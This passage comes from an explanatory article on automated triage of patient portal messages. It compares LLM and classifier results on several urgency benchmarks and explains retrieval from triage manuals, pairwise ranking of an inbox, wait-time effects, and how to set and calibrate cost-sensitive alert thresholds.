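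Examples in the prompt shift this judgement too. Zhou and Li tested prompts with no examples, with four and with twelve. One of the twelve, labelled "schedule a visit", describes a girl who has turned pale and unresponsive four times in a year and whose scans have come back normal. The label is defensible because the episodes are over and doctors are already investigating, but it pairs frightening words with fairly low urgency. A model imitating the example might also assign fairly low urgency to a patient whose symptoms are still going on.

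None of this lets a model take the patient's atrial fibrillation into account. Zhou and Li gave their models only the patient's text, and Moura Junior and colleagues also left out earlier messages. An LLM could use the diagnosis if someone put her record into the prompt.

### Six LLMs on 300 questions

Zhou and Li ran the word-count models, BioBERT and six LLMs on their 300 test questions, 26 of which the researchers themselves had labeled as emergencies. The table shows the results for BioBERT and for each of the four strongest LLMs at its best prompt setting. The counts are calculated from the rates and paired comparisons that Zhou and Li published.

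| Model | Macro-F1 (95% interval) | Correct labels, of 300 | Emergencies recognised, of 26 | Other questions labelled emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 0.378 (0.316–0.435) | 129 | 7 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 12 examples | 0.404 (0.351–0.457) | 122 | 16 | 29 |
| Qwen3-8B, 4 examples | 0.444 (0.388–0.498) | 143 | 15 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 12 examples | 0.464 (0.402–0.520) | 152 | 11 | 21 |
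| Claude Haiku 4.5, 12 examples | 0.475 (0.413–0.532) | 142 | 17 | 18 |

These are poor results. A program that answered "self-care" every time would get 144 labels right, more than any of these models except Llama, though its macro-F1 would be only 0.16. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best macro-F1 but missed 9 of the 26 emergencies.

A missed emergency is more dangerous the lower the model ranks it. BioBERT had an emergency recall of 0.269 and put 8 of the 26 emergencies at least two levels too low, where a patient might wait days or get no reply. The four LLMs in the table put every emergency they missed only one level too low, in the class for review within 24 to 48 hours. Zhou and Li give a 95% interval of 0 to 0 for the LLMs' rate of serious misses. The interval has no width because they estimated it by repeatedly resampling their own results, and resampling 26 cases without a serious miss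 can never produce one. An exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 13%.

GPT-4o-mini had the lowest macro-F1 of these four LLMs but missed the fewest urgent messages. Of the 63 test questions in the two most urgent classes, it put 62 in one of those classes (a recall of 0.984), while Claude Haiku 4.5 put 55 there (0.873). GPT-4o-mini missed so few because it assigned high urgency very freely. The published scores imply that it placed at least 171 of the 300 questions in the two most urgent classes, including at least 109 of the 237 that didn't belong there. It rated 88 of the 144 self-care questions too urgent.

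Macro-F1 heavily penalises a model that often overestimates urgency, because it treats overestimates and underestimates alike. A clinic that wants a first screen, with a nurse checking the flagged questions, might reasonably prefer the model with the lower score. It would have to accept that the model flags more than half of all questions.

Emergency recall is very uncertain because there are only 26 emergencies. Claude Haiku 4.5's recall of 0.654 has an interval from 0.462 to 0.846, and BioBERT's interval is 0.115 to 0.462. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini differ by one patient on this measure. They differ by seven questions on the broader measure of urgent-or-higher recall, where their intervals (0.794 to 0.952 and 0.952 to 1.000) meet only at 0.952.

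The macro-F1 intervals of Claude Haiku 4.5 and BioBERT overlap, but this doesn't rule out a real difference, because both models answered the same questions. Zhou and Li therefore also used McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that exactly one of the two models got right. Claude Haiku 4.5 alone was right on 62 questions and BioBERT alone on 49, a split that chance could easily produce (p = 0.255). Llama 3.1 8B did better against BioBERT, at 70 to 47 (p = 0.042), but this is weak evidence because it was one of ten comparisons.

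The LLMs' lead also came from the examples in the prompt. With no examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.374, slightly below BioBERT. Four examples raised its score to 0.422, and twelve raised it to 0.475. More examples didn't always help. Llama's score fell from 0.375 to 0.351 with four examples, then rose to 0.464 with twelve, and Qwen did best with four. Zhou and Li chose each model's best setting by its score on the 300 test questions, which slightly inflates the LLMs' results. BioBERT was trained on labels that the researchers would often have corrected.

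Models with the same recall can differ widely in how many false alarms they raise. Logistic regression on word counts, trained on equal numbers of questions from each class (a result not shown in the table), recognised 17 of the 26 emergencies, the same number as Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it also labelled 69 other questions as emergencies, compared with 18 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Messages from real clinics

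Zhou and Li tested six LLMs, all from 2025 or earlier and most of them small, on questions from a website. Larger models have done much better on some clinics' own messages. Moura Junior and colleagues prompted six LLMs without examples and compared the answers with the majority view of their five epilepsy specialists, who had judged 60 of the 503 messages urgent.

| Model | Urgent messages caught, of 60 | False alarms, of 443 |
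|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 59 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49 | 53 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47 | 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 82 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 34 | 23 |

GPT-5 has a high sensitivity of 98%. The models below it show the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, except Gemma 3 27B, which has more misses and more false alarms than GPT-4o.

Moura Junior and colleagues give more emphasis to another comparison, limited to the 384 messages on which all five specialists agreed. Five of the six models caught every urgent message in this set, but that does not justify the study's conclusion that such systems can safely rule out urgency. Only 13 of the messages were urgent, so the interval for sensitivity still extends down to 75%. Requiring unanimity also excluded 47 of the 60 urgent messages, presumably the less obvious ones, and these included all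 seven that GPT-4o missed.

Nguyen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-based triage of Hematology/Oncology patient messages*, report similar figures from a Kaiser Permanente cancer service in California. Their unnamed LLM was given a few examples and reached 97.6% sensitivity and 84.5% specificity. The study covered 10,683 messages, but the percentages fit a scored sample of 100, in which the LLM caught 41 of 42 urgent messages and wrongly flagged 9 of the 58 others. An ordinary inbox would contain a far smaller share of urgent messages than that sample.

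Shifa and colleagues fine-tuned the LLM GPT-4o on messages from a health system in Illinois, and it labelled urgency with 97.5% accuracy. But they had only 280 labelled messages for training and testing combined, and it is hard to tell from accuracy alone how many urgent messages the model missed.

Models released in 2026 have given the best results and the worst. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 case descriptions, half of them emergencies, and submitted each one three times to six chatbots in August 2026, without added instructions. Some descriptions included misleading remarks similar to "I probably slept on it", in which patients played down their symptoms or relatives suggested a wrong cause. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen 3.8-MAX, DeepSeek V4 and the Chinese health chatbot Ant Afu sent every emergency to hospital all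 three times. Kimi 3.0 did so in 98.7% of its answers to the emergencies and Claude Opus 4.8 in 93.3%. For the non-emergencies, at least 96% of each chatbot's answers correctly did not send the patient to an emergency department.

The chatbots were weaker at telling cases that needed a routine appointment from those that could be watched at home. They recognised between 52% and 88% of the cases that belonged at home. Their answers also varied between runs. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same triage level in all three runs for 78% of the cases. For 3 of the 25 emergencies, at least one of its answers didn't send the patient to hospital, which a single run could have missed.

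Basu and colleagues tested models of nearly the same age on real text messages and got surprisingly poor results. The prompt told the models to put safety first and lean towards escalation.

| Method | Hazards found, of 165 | False alarms, of 1,835 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 10 | 32 |
| Word counts with logistic regression | 160 | 1,665 |
| Sentence vectors with XGBoost | 70 | 507 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 10 |
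| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 237 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 252 |

XGBoost is a method that combines many small decision trees. The word-count model flagged 91% of all messages, so its apparent win is misleading. A fairer measure is the chance that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless message. This was 59% for the word-count model, and random guessing would give 50%. At a higher threshold that left 80% of harmless messages unflagged, the model found 30% of the hazards. GPT-5.5 found 32% and left 86% of harmless messages unflagged, so a leading LLM of 2026 was only somewhat better than counting words.

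Basu and colleagues blame the language of the messages, which was simpler and more colloquial than what doctors write for invented patients. On 41 messages scripted by physicians, GPT-5.5 found 23 of 27 hazards (85%) and Claude Opus 4.7 found 22, which gives this explanation some support. But slang seems too small a cause for such a drop, since these models can generally read it. The three physicians, who read the same messages, agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.82, while the kappa between GPT-5.5 and the physicians' final labels works out at about 0.13.

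A mismatch in definitions might explain more. The physicians counted mental health symptoms, substance use and problems in pregnancy as hazards, along with the usual emergencies. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged only 13 of 2,000 messages despite being told to be cautious, which suggests that it used a much narrower definition than the physicians did. The trained models learned from the physicians' labels and still did badly, but they had only 570 training messages. About 47 of those contained a hazard, if hazards were as common there as in the test set.

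### Giving the model a triage manual

Nurses who triage by telephone use books of protocols, which list for each complaint the questions to ask and the answers that call for an ambulance. An LLM can be given the relevant pages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The program first cuts the book into passages and converts each into a vector that represents its meaning. When a message arrives, the program converts that too and looks for the passages whose vectors point in the most similar direction, measured by

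cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. The closest passages go into the prompt along with the message, and the LLM produces a label as before.

This could help with the invented message. A protocol on arm weakness would give the model the rule that sudden weakness on one side needs an ambulance, whatever the patient thinks caused it. But the program has to find that protocol first. A single vector for the whole message mostly reflects its main subject, a prescription, so the closest passage may well be the one on refills. The LLM would then receive authoritative guidance on the wrong problem. Searching separately for each sentence reduces that risk but also retrieves more irrelevant pages.

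Another approach is to use a knowledge graph, which stores a triage book's contents as linked items, so that "arm weakness" connects to "stroke" and "stroke" to "call an ambulance". In *Detecting emergencies in patient portal messages*, Liu, Wright and colleagues (2025) built one from a book with 225 protocols. They wanted to warn patients whose messages described an emergency to seek help at once instead of waiting for a portal reply.

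They compared four set-ups on 1,020 messages sent to Vanderbilt University Medical Center in 2022 and early 2023. The first was an LLM with only a prompt, and the second added ordinary retrieval of passages. The third searched the graph for items close in meaning to the message. The fourth grouped the graph into clusters of related items and drew on those, so it depended less on finding the single right page. The fourth did best, with a sensitivity of 0.98, a specificity of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.99, clearly ahead of the LLM alone and of ordinary retrieval. If one message in 100 were an emergency, about half of its alarms would still be false, which is an excellent rate for this kind of work.

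Other tests of retrieval are less encouraging. *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering* describes a system that combined a graph with ordinary retrieval to answer surgical patients' questions. The system handled 12 of 14 life-threatening cases correctly (86%, with an interval from 60% to 96%). It got wrong a case of a hot, swollen, painful leg, which is a typical sign of a blood clot, and one of sudden loss of feeling in an arm, which is very close to the invented message.

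Basu and colleagues retrieved labelled messages instead of manual pages. For each new message, the program found the eight most similar ones, drawn from both the hazardous and the harmless, among 1,280 that physicians had already judged. With these examples, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both found all 27 hazards in the scripted messages. In the real messages, however, the examples reduced the number of hazards found from 53 to 43 for GPT-5.5 and from 49 to 36 for Claude Opus 4.7, although both models also raised fewer false alarms. Basu and colleagues suspect that the collection was too small to contain good matches for the way these patients write. Liu and colleagues' method doesn't depend on finding a similar earlier message, which may be one reason it did better, but the two studies also differed in their patients and in what they asked the models to detect.

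The model also can't learn from a triage manual that this patient has atrial fibrillation. A telephone nurse would see it in the patient's record and ask her whether she can lift the arm.

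## Ranking the inbox instead of labelling each message

A nurse who opens an inbox of 30 messages needs an order to read them in, and labels provide only part of that order. If a model labels ten messages "schedule a visit", the nurse can't tell from the label which of the ten to read first. The labels also depend on where someone drew the line between classes, and clinicians draw it in different places. Gatto and colleagues therefore gave the model the simpler task of choosing which of two patients a doctor should see first. Enough of these comparisons produce an order for the whole inbox.

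People can still disagree about the simpler question of which of two messages is more urgent. Two clinicians who compared the same 20 PMR-Bench pairs reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63, a chance-corrected measure of agreement much like kappa. In that small sample, there was no sign that clinicians agree more on comparisons than on labels.

### From pairs to an order

The prompt presents one message as already in the inbox and the other as newly arrived, and asks whether the new one is more urgent. The model has to answer YES or NO, and the program records the probability it gives to YES. Then the program swaps the two messages and asks again. The message with the higher probability when it was the new one wins the pair, by a margin of

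η = P(YES when the winner is the new message) − P(YES when the loser is the new message).

The swap is needed because an LLM's answer often depends on which text comes first. Suppose the model compares the refill request with the weak arm to a message about a fever of 102°F with spots in the throat. It gives YES a probability of 0.70 when the arm message is new and 0.60 when the fever message is new. A single comparison would have favoured whichever message was new. Using both comparisons, the difference of 0.10 favours the arm message.

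An inbox of *n* messages contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 30 messages make 435 pairs and, at two questions per pair, 870 questions. Each win earns a message 1 + η points, and the program sorts the inbox by total points.

The table below shows the calculation for four messages: the weak arm, the fever, a cough that has come and gone for a month, and a question about where to get a COVID test. Each row shows the points a message earns against the others. The margins are invented.

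| Message | Against arm | Against fever | Against cough | Against test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0 | – | 1.60 | 1.80 | 3.40 |
| Weak arm | – | 1.10 | 0 | 1.70 | 2.80 |
| Cough | 1.05 | 0 | – | 1.50 | 2.55 |
| COVID test | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The model made one bad mistake, ranking the message about a cough above the arm message, which came from the woman with the possible stroke. Three messages now have two wins each, so their margins determine the order, and the fever message ranks first even though it lost its direct comparison with the arm message. The mistake moved the woman's message down one place. A classifier that mistook it for an ordinary refill request could have put it among the routine messages.

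The example also contains a circle: the arm beats the fever, the fever beats the cough, and the cough beats the arm. No order can satisfy all three answers. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend counting such circles before trusting a ranking, using

ζ = 1 − (number of circles / largest possible number of circles).

Four messages allow at most two circles, so the example scores 0.5. A clinic can run this check on its own inbox without any labels. It should also rank the same inbox twice to see whether the order changes, because the two checks can give conflicting results. When three small LLMs compared emergency department patients, Llama 3 8B produced the fewest contradictions but the least repeatable rankings, while Qwen2.5 7B produced the most contradictions but the most repeatable rankings. All three were far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Neither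 check can detect errors that a model makes consistently.

### Training on comparisons

Gatto and colleagues trained models in two ways, taking the right answers mostly from the urgency levels they had inferred from clinicians' replies. The first, UrgentSFT, fine-tunes an LLM to answer the YES/NO question. The second, UrgentReward, uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. It assumes that every item has a hidden score *u* and that the chance of winning a comparison depends only on the gap between two scores:

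P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_i − u_j)).

Training shows the network two messages whose correct order is known and adjusts it to reduce

loss = −log P(the more urgent message beats the less urgent one).

If the network scores the more urgent message 2.0 and the other 0.5, the probability it assigns to the correct order is 82% and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 18% and the loss rises to 1.70. Training therefore makes the largest corrections when the less urgent message scores much higher than the more urgent one.

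UrgentReward's prompt contains one patient's message and a request for a more urgent one, and the network scores other real messages as answers to that request. To compare two patients, the program scores each message as an answer to the other and ranks the one with the higher score as more urgent. This design let the researchers start from existing networks already trained on 26 million comparisons to score answers, and it needed less data. With about 2,300 training triplets (a message plus one more urgent and one less urgent), the 8-billion-parameter UrgentReward model got 84% of the Reddit pairs right, while an UrgentSFT model of the same size got 69%.

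### Easy pairs and hard pairs

In PMR-Bench, a pair's difficulty depends on how far apart its two messages are on the six-level urgency scale. Easy pairs are at least four levels apart, medium pairs are two or three, and hard pairs are one. The table shows the share of correct answers on real portal messages. Random guessing would get 50%.

| Model | Easy (51 pairs) | Medium (274) | Hard (241) | All (566) |
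|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, untuned | 86% | 64% | 56% | 63% |
| MedGemma 27B, untuned | 80% | 74% | 60% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, untuned | 90% | 76% | 58% | 70% |
| UrgentReward 8B | 92% | 81% | 63% | 74% |
| MedGemma 27B with UrgentSFT | 92% | 78% | 72% | 77% |

The best model, a tuned version of Google's medical LLM MedGemma, got 92% of the 51 easy pairs right (95% interval roughly 82% to 97%) and 72% of the hard ones. It made about four errors on the easy pairs, where an error can mean putting a stuffy nose ahead of an emergency. Errors on hard pairs vary in importance, but the published accuracy figures don't separate the serious ones from the minor ones. Confusing Levels 5 and 6 hardly matters, since neither patient needs a visit, but confusing Levels 1 and 2 may delay someone who needs an ambulance.

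Qwen3-32B did much worse when it wrote out its reasoning first, with 53% correct overall and 41% on hard pairs. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which treated the model's answer as certain after it had reasoned. If the model said YES in both orders, the result was a tie, which counted as an error. The hospital's messages had to stay on a secure server with a single 40-gigabyte graphics card, so the researchers could not test any leading commercial model on them.

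The models also received part of each patient's record, including diagnoses and medicines, which is where the woman's atrial fibrillation would appear. On messages that the research team wrote and paired with real records, adding the record raised the tuned MedGemma from 70% to 73%, but it made no real difference to the tuned Qwen3-32B and lowered GPT-OSS 120B from 62% to 59%.

On the same messages, GPT-OSS ranked 64% of pairs correctly when the less urgent patient was a woman but only 32% when it was a man. One or two hard-to-rank messages could have caused what looks like a serious bias towards men, because the pair counts imply that only five of the 30 patients were men.

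### Scoring the whole list

The usual score for a ranking, NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), comes from web search. It gives each item a relevance value, divides that by a discount that grows slowly down the list, and adds up the results:

DCG = sum of (relevance of the item at position *i*) / log₂(*i* + 1).

NDCG is the DCG divided by the DCG of a perfect order, so its maximum is 1. Researchers often count only the first ten positions and call the result NDCG@10. This suits web search, where few people look past the first page, but it suits a patient inbox less well because every message needs an answer.

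Suppose an inbox of 30 has two urgent messages, each with relevance 1, and the rest have relevance 0.

| Positions of the urgent messages | NDCG, whole list | NDCG@10 | T-NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 11 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1 and 30 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0 |

Moving an urgent message from 11th place to last costs 0.04 on the whole-list score and nothing on NDCG@10. Gatto and colleagues therefore turn the list upside down, score it again and subtract:

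T-NDCG = NDCG(list) − NDCG(reversed list).

An urgent message in last place comes first in the reversed list, so subtracting the reversed list's score cancels the credit for an urgent message at the top of the original. A random order scores zero on average. However, in an inbox of 30, the corrected score is the same whether an urgent message is 11th or 20th.

The researchers sorted one inbox of about 30 messages from each source. On the real portal messages, MedGemma scored 0.75 on T-NDCG@10 when tuned to make comparisons and 0.66 when tuned to assign levels. A tuned Qwen3-8B scored 0.77 with comparisons. However, the untuned Qwen3-32B did worse with comparisons (0.42) than with levels (0.62), and on the Reddit inbox the tuned MedGemma did about equally well either way. Comparisons seem to help some tuned models, but one inbox per source is weak evidence for preferring them in general.

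### A miss becomes a delay

Ranking puts every message in one queue instead of separating flagged from unflagged messages, so a badly ranked emergency is read late. The delay depends on the message's position and how fast the clinician reads. At four minutes per message, roughly the pace of the Michigan doctors' inboxes, the 30th message waits nearly two hours. If the clinician manages ten messages a day, it waits until the third day, or longer if new messages are ranked above it.

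Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration worked out this effect for software that moves suspicious scans up a radiologist's queue. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, give the average wait of an urgent case as

sensitivity × (average wait if flagged) + (1 − sensitivity) × (average wait if unflagged).

With 95% sensitivity, 89% specificity and ten minutes per scan, the software cut the average wait for urgent cases by about an hour in a busy clinic and about two minutes in a quiet one, where short queues already kept waits low.

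Ranking can shorten the average wait for urgent patients but lengthen the wait for those the software misses. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence*, simulated about a million chest X-rays at a German university hospital. Sorting by urgency cut the average time to a report for a collapsed lung from 80 to 36 minutes, but the longest time rose from 890 to 1,178 minutes. Making the software more sensitive, so that it missed 5% of collapsed lungs instead of 18%, raised the longest time further, to 1,293 minutes, probably because the extra false alarms went ahead of the few cases it still missed.

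Triage software can also delay care for emergencies it was not designed to find. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), another FDA simulation, modelled a tool that looked only for strokes caused by a blocked large artery. At the tool's best setting, patients with bleeding around the brain waited up to 15 minutes longer than without it, and with more false alarms the delay grew to about 50 minutes. An inbox ranker that recognises chest pain well but suicidal despair badly would similarly delay replies to suicidal patients.

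All these calculations assume that people read from the top. Many do, including some of the 11 primary care clinicians whom Apathy and colleagues watched, but others in that group dealt with quick messages first. One cleared documents and test results before opening any patient messages. Another had left a request for a specialist's name unanswered for six days while thinking about it. Urgent messages often require a look at the patient's chart, so a clinician who starts with the quick ones may skip messages that a ranker put at the top. A short separate list, like the "Priority Items" section that most of the 11 opened first, may get attention more reliably than the top of a long list.

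### Objections to ranking

A ranking orders messages by urgency but doesn't show whether any of them needs immediate attention. Some message is always first, even on a day when nothing is urgent, and if all 30 patients in an inbox need help immediately, one of them is still ranked 30th. Gatto and colleagues don't include an alert for urgent messages and rely on clinicians getting through every message, typically within two or three business days. A clinic could add an invented message of known urgency to the comparisons and alert a nurse to any message that ranks above it, but this would bring back the division between urgent and routine that ranking was meant to avoid.

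Low-ranked messages may also wait indefinitely as new ones arrive above them. The researchers suggest counting time in the inbox towards a message's rank, since some health systems require a reply within 72 hours. Baltruschat and colleagues tested a similar rule, which moved any X-ray to the front once it had waited too long. The rule cut the longest wait for an X-ray showing a collapsed lung from 1,178 to 979 minutes and raised the average wait by only three minutes.

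The number of comparisons is a problem for large inboxes, since 300 messages make 44,850 pairs. Gatto and colleagues reply that a program can re-sort the inbox while the clinician is away or seeing patients, and can reuse earlier answers. Reusing answers is the stronger reply, because an emergency can't wait for an overnight sort, and adding one message to an inbox of 30 takes only 60 new questions.

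Comparing only some of the pairs takes less work. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites earlier work in which ranking by number of wins and ranking by Bradley-Terry scores gave almost the same order when every pair was available, while Bradley-Terry did slightly better when some were missing. But skipping too many pairs makes the order unstable. In a simulation with 30 items, Pokharel and colleagues repeatedly ranked the same list, each time using a different random fifth of the comparisons, and any two rankings typically disagreed about the order of more than a fifth of all pairs.

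## Setting the threshold: how many false alarms is one catch worth?

A clinic that pages nurses about urgent messages has to decide how likely an emergency must be before the software sends a page. Say a model gives a refill request that also mentions a weak arm a 10% chance of being urgent. If that estimate is right, about one in ten such messages would come from a patient who needs help now, and the other nine would interrupt a nurse unnecessarily. Paging makes sense if missing that one patient would do more harm than the nine false alarms.

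Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the standard rule for such choices. Let *p* be the probability that a message is urgent, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Leaving the message unflagged costs p × C_FN on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_FP. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

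p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

| One miss is as bad as | Flag messages above |
|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 50% |
| 4 false alarms | 20% |
| 9 false alarms | 10% |
| 19 false alarms | 5% |
| 50 false alarms | 2% |
| 99 false alarms | 1% |

Software that picks the more probable of two labels has a threshold of 50%. This threshold counts a missed urgent message and a false alarm as equally bad, which few clinics would accept.

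Both costs measure how much worse a wrong decision is than the right one, so C_FN is the harm of a miss minus the cost of catching the message. Elkan found a mistake in the cost table of a well-known set of loan data, which charges the bank for refusing a good customer but not for refusing a bad one, although the bank does the same thing both times. In triage, the equivalent mistake is to count the nurse's time only when a page turns out to be false. This hardly matters when the harm of a miss is 50 times the cost of a page, but when it is only twice the cost, the mistake lowers the threshold from 50% to 33%.

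The rule gives the right answer only if the probabilities are accurate, all misses are equally bad, all false alarms are equally bad, and staff have time for every flag.

A missed stroke is far worse than a missed wound infection. Elkan's general rule allows for such differences by adding up the expected loss from each possible action. In the earlier example, a BERT-type model labelled the arm message "schedule a visit" but gave it a 10% chance of needing emergency referral and a 24% chance of needing review within 48 hours. If missing an emergency is as bad as 500 false alarms and missing a 48-hour case is as bad as 20, leaving the message unflagged has an expected loss of 0.10 × 500 + 0.24 × 20 = 54.8 false alarms, while flagging it has an expected loss of 0.66. The clinic should therefore flag the message, even though the model rated it most likely to be routine.

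Each false alarm also does more harm when there are more of them, because of the alert fatigue that *Progress in sepsis prediction models* warns about.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if about 2% of the messages it scores at 2% are urgent, about 30% of those it scores at 30%, and so on. A model can rank messages well and still be badly calibrated. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, illustrate this by dividing every score by ten. The order of the patients stays the same, but a patient with a 40% risk appears to have a 4% risk. With a 2% threshold, a triage model with this fault would flag only messages whose true probability of being urgent was above 20%.

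*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model used with a single threshold needs to be calibrated only around that threshold. It is enough that messages scored at or above 2% are urgent at least 2% of the time, and that those scored below 2% are urgent less often than that. A clinic can check this roughly with labelled messages from its own inbox. If it later changes how many false alarms it will accept for one catch, the threshold moves and the model has to be calibrated at the new one.

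Flores and colleagues note that developers often train medical models on data with a larger share of positive cases than the models will meet in use. Elkan gives a correction, which is simplest in odds, p / (1 − p):

corrected odds = model's odds × (odds of urgency in the clinic / odds of urgency in the training data).

Suppose half the training messages were urgent but only 3% of the clinic's are. A score of 50% then means a true probability of 3%, and the right cutoff for a 50-to-1 cost ratio is a score of about 39%. A clinic that applied the 2% threshold to the uncorrected scores would be treating a miss as about 1,600 times as bad as a false alarm. The correction works only if the clinic's urgent messages resemble the urgent ones in the training data, and its routine messages resemble the routine ones. That would not be true between an epilepsy clinic and a general practice.

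*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) suggests letting the software abstain and pass doubtful cases to a person when its probabilities can't be trusted. In a portal inbox where staff read every message, they already read the unflagged ones, but later than the flagged ones.

### Putting the costs into training

Developers can also build the cost ratio into the model. Class weighting multiplies the penalty for errors on urgent messages by a weight *w*:

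loss = −[w × y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)],

where *y* is 1 for an urgent message and 0 for any other. With w = 50, the model learns to give odds about 50 times too high. A message with a true probability of 2% then scores about 50%, so the ordinary 50% cutoff does the work of a 2% threshold.

Changing the mix of training messages has a similar effect. Elkan proved that a developer can make a 50% cutoff act like a threshold of *t* by multiplying the number of non-urgent examples by t / (1 − t). If one catch is worth 50 false alarms, that means keeping about 19 of 970 non-urgent messages and discarding the rest. Developers can instead duplicate the urgent messages or create artificial ones by blending real ones, a method called SMOTE.

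*Solving the class imbalance problem using ensemble algorithm* reports how giving true cases more weight in training affected a screening model for aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery. In the first of seven test rounds, doubling the weight raised sensitivity from 77% to 87% and lowered specificity from 79% to 65%. Lowering the threshold also raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, but doesn't require retraining the model.

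Elkan therefore advised developers to train on the data as they are and apply the costs afterwards, and later evidence supports this. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) used ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients to compare training on the original data with three methods of making the two classes equally common. None of the three improved how well the models ranked patients, and they generally made calibration worse. An earlier study of logistic regression, *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, found that models trained with such corrections strongly overestimated the probability of the rare class, especially where cases were rarest. The problem often goes unnoticed, as none of the 71 empirical studies reviewed in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reported a measure of calibration.

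This evidence is only indirect for triage, because Andersen and colleagues' models used measurements such as age and blood glucose, not patients' messages. Rebalancing also addresses a problem with some methods. Elkan notes that a standard decision-tree program, trained on data with one rare class, often simplifies its tree until it gives everything the common label. He recommends simplifying the tree less and smoothing the probabilities instead of rebalancing the data.

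### Fixing the sensitivity instead

A clinic that can't agree on a cost ratio may set a target, such as catching 90% of urgent messages, and lower the threshold until the model reaches it. The clinic then has to accept however many false alarms result. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* gives an example from intensive care, where a model predicted deaths within 30 days. Finding 90% of the deaths meant flagging 37 of every 100 patients in one American database and 75 of every 100 in another.

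The alternative was to flag only the 10% of patients at highest risk, which found 52% of deaths in the first database and 34% in the second. From the published rates, moving from that limit to the 90% target adds between five and six false alarms per extra death found in the first database and about 11 in the second. Using the same target for both therefore implies that missing a death is twice as bad in the second group of hospitals as in the first, although nobody had decided that.

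### Net benefit

Net benefit puts catches and false alarms on one scale. For a threshold *t* and *n* messages,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t / (1 − t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of catches and false alarms. The factor t / (1 − t) equals C_FP / C_FN, so at 50 to 1 each false alarm cancels one-fiftieth of a catch. Vickers and colleagues compare it to an exchange rate between two currencies.

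The system described earlier caught 27 of 30 urgent messages among 1,000 and raised 97 false alarms. If one catch is worth 50 false alarms, its net benefit is 0.027 − 0.097/50, or 0.025. That is equivalent to catching 25 urgent messages per 1,000 with no false alarms. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of zero, and flagging everything has a net benefit of 0.011.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, gives a simple way to make these two comparisons. A model beats flagging nothing if its positive predictive value is above the threshold, and it beats flagging everything if the urgent share of unflagged messages is below it. In the example, the positive predictive value is 22% and 0.34% of unflagged messages are urgent, so the system is worth using at any threshold between those figures, or any cost ratio from about 4 to 291.

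Some systems with high sensitivity fail this test. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* compared an app's ratings of 2,274 walk-in emergency patients with those of professional triage staff. The app caught 93.9% of the urgent patients, but 75 (20%) of the 372 patients it rated non-urgent were urgent. If missing an urgent patient is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm, treating everyone as urgent would have been better than using the app.

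Hoessly also explains that a model whose scores are too low can do worse than flagging every message, because it leaves urgent ones unflagged. This is most likely when the threshold is below the prevalence, such as a 2% threshold in a clinic where 3% of messages are urgent. Scores that are too high cause too many routine messages to be flagged, which does harm mainly at high thresholds.

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. Vickers and colleagues warn against using the curve to choose the threshold, which they call a frequent misunderstanding. A clinic should first decide what range of false alarms per catch is reasonable, based on its own values rather than the models' performance, and then see which model does best within that range.

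### Six models in an epilepsy clinic

The epilepsy study by Moura Junior and colleagues at Mass General Brigham shows how much these choices matter. They drew their 503 messages at random from 5,827 that patients or caregivers sent the clinic between 2016 and early 2020, using only the first message of each thread. The five neurologists labelled a message urgent if it needed immediate clinical attention and non-urgent if it could wait until the next business day. The prompt gave the six LLMs nearly the same definitions, with "I'm out of medication" as an example of an urgent message.

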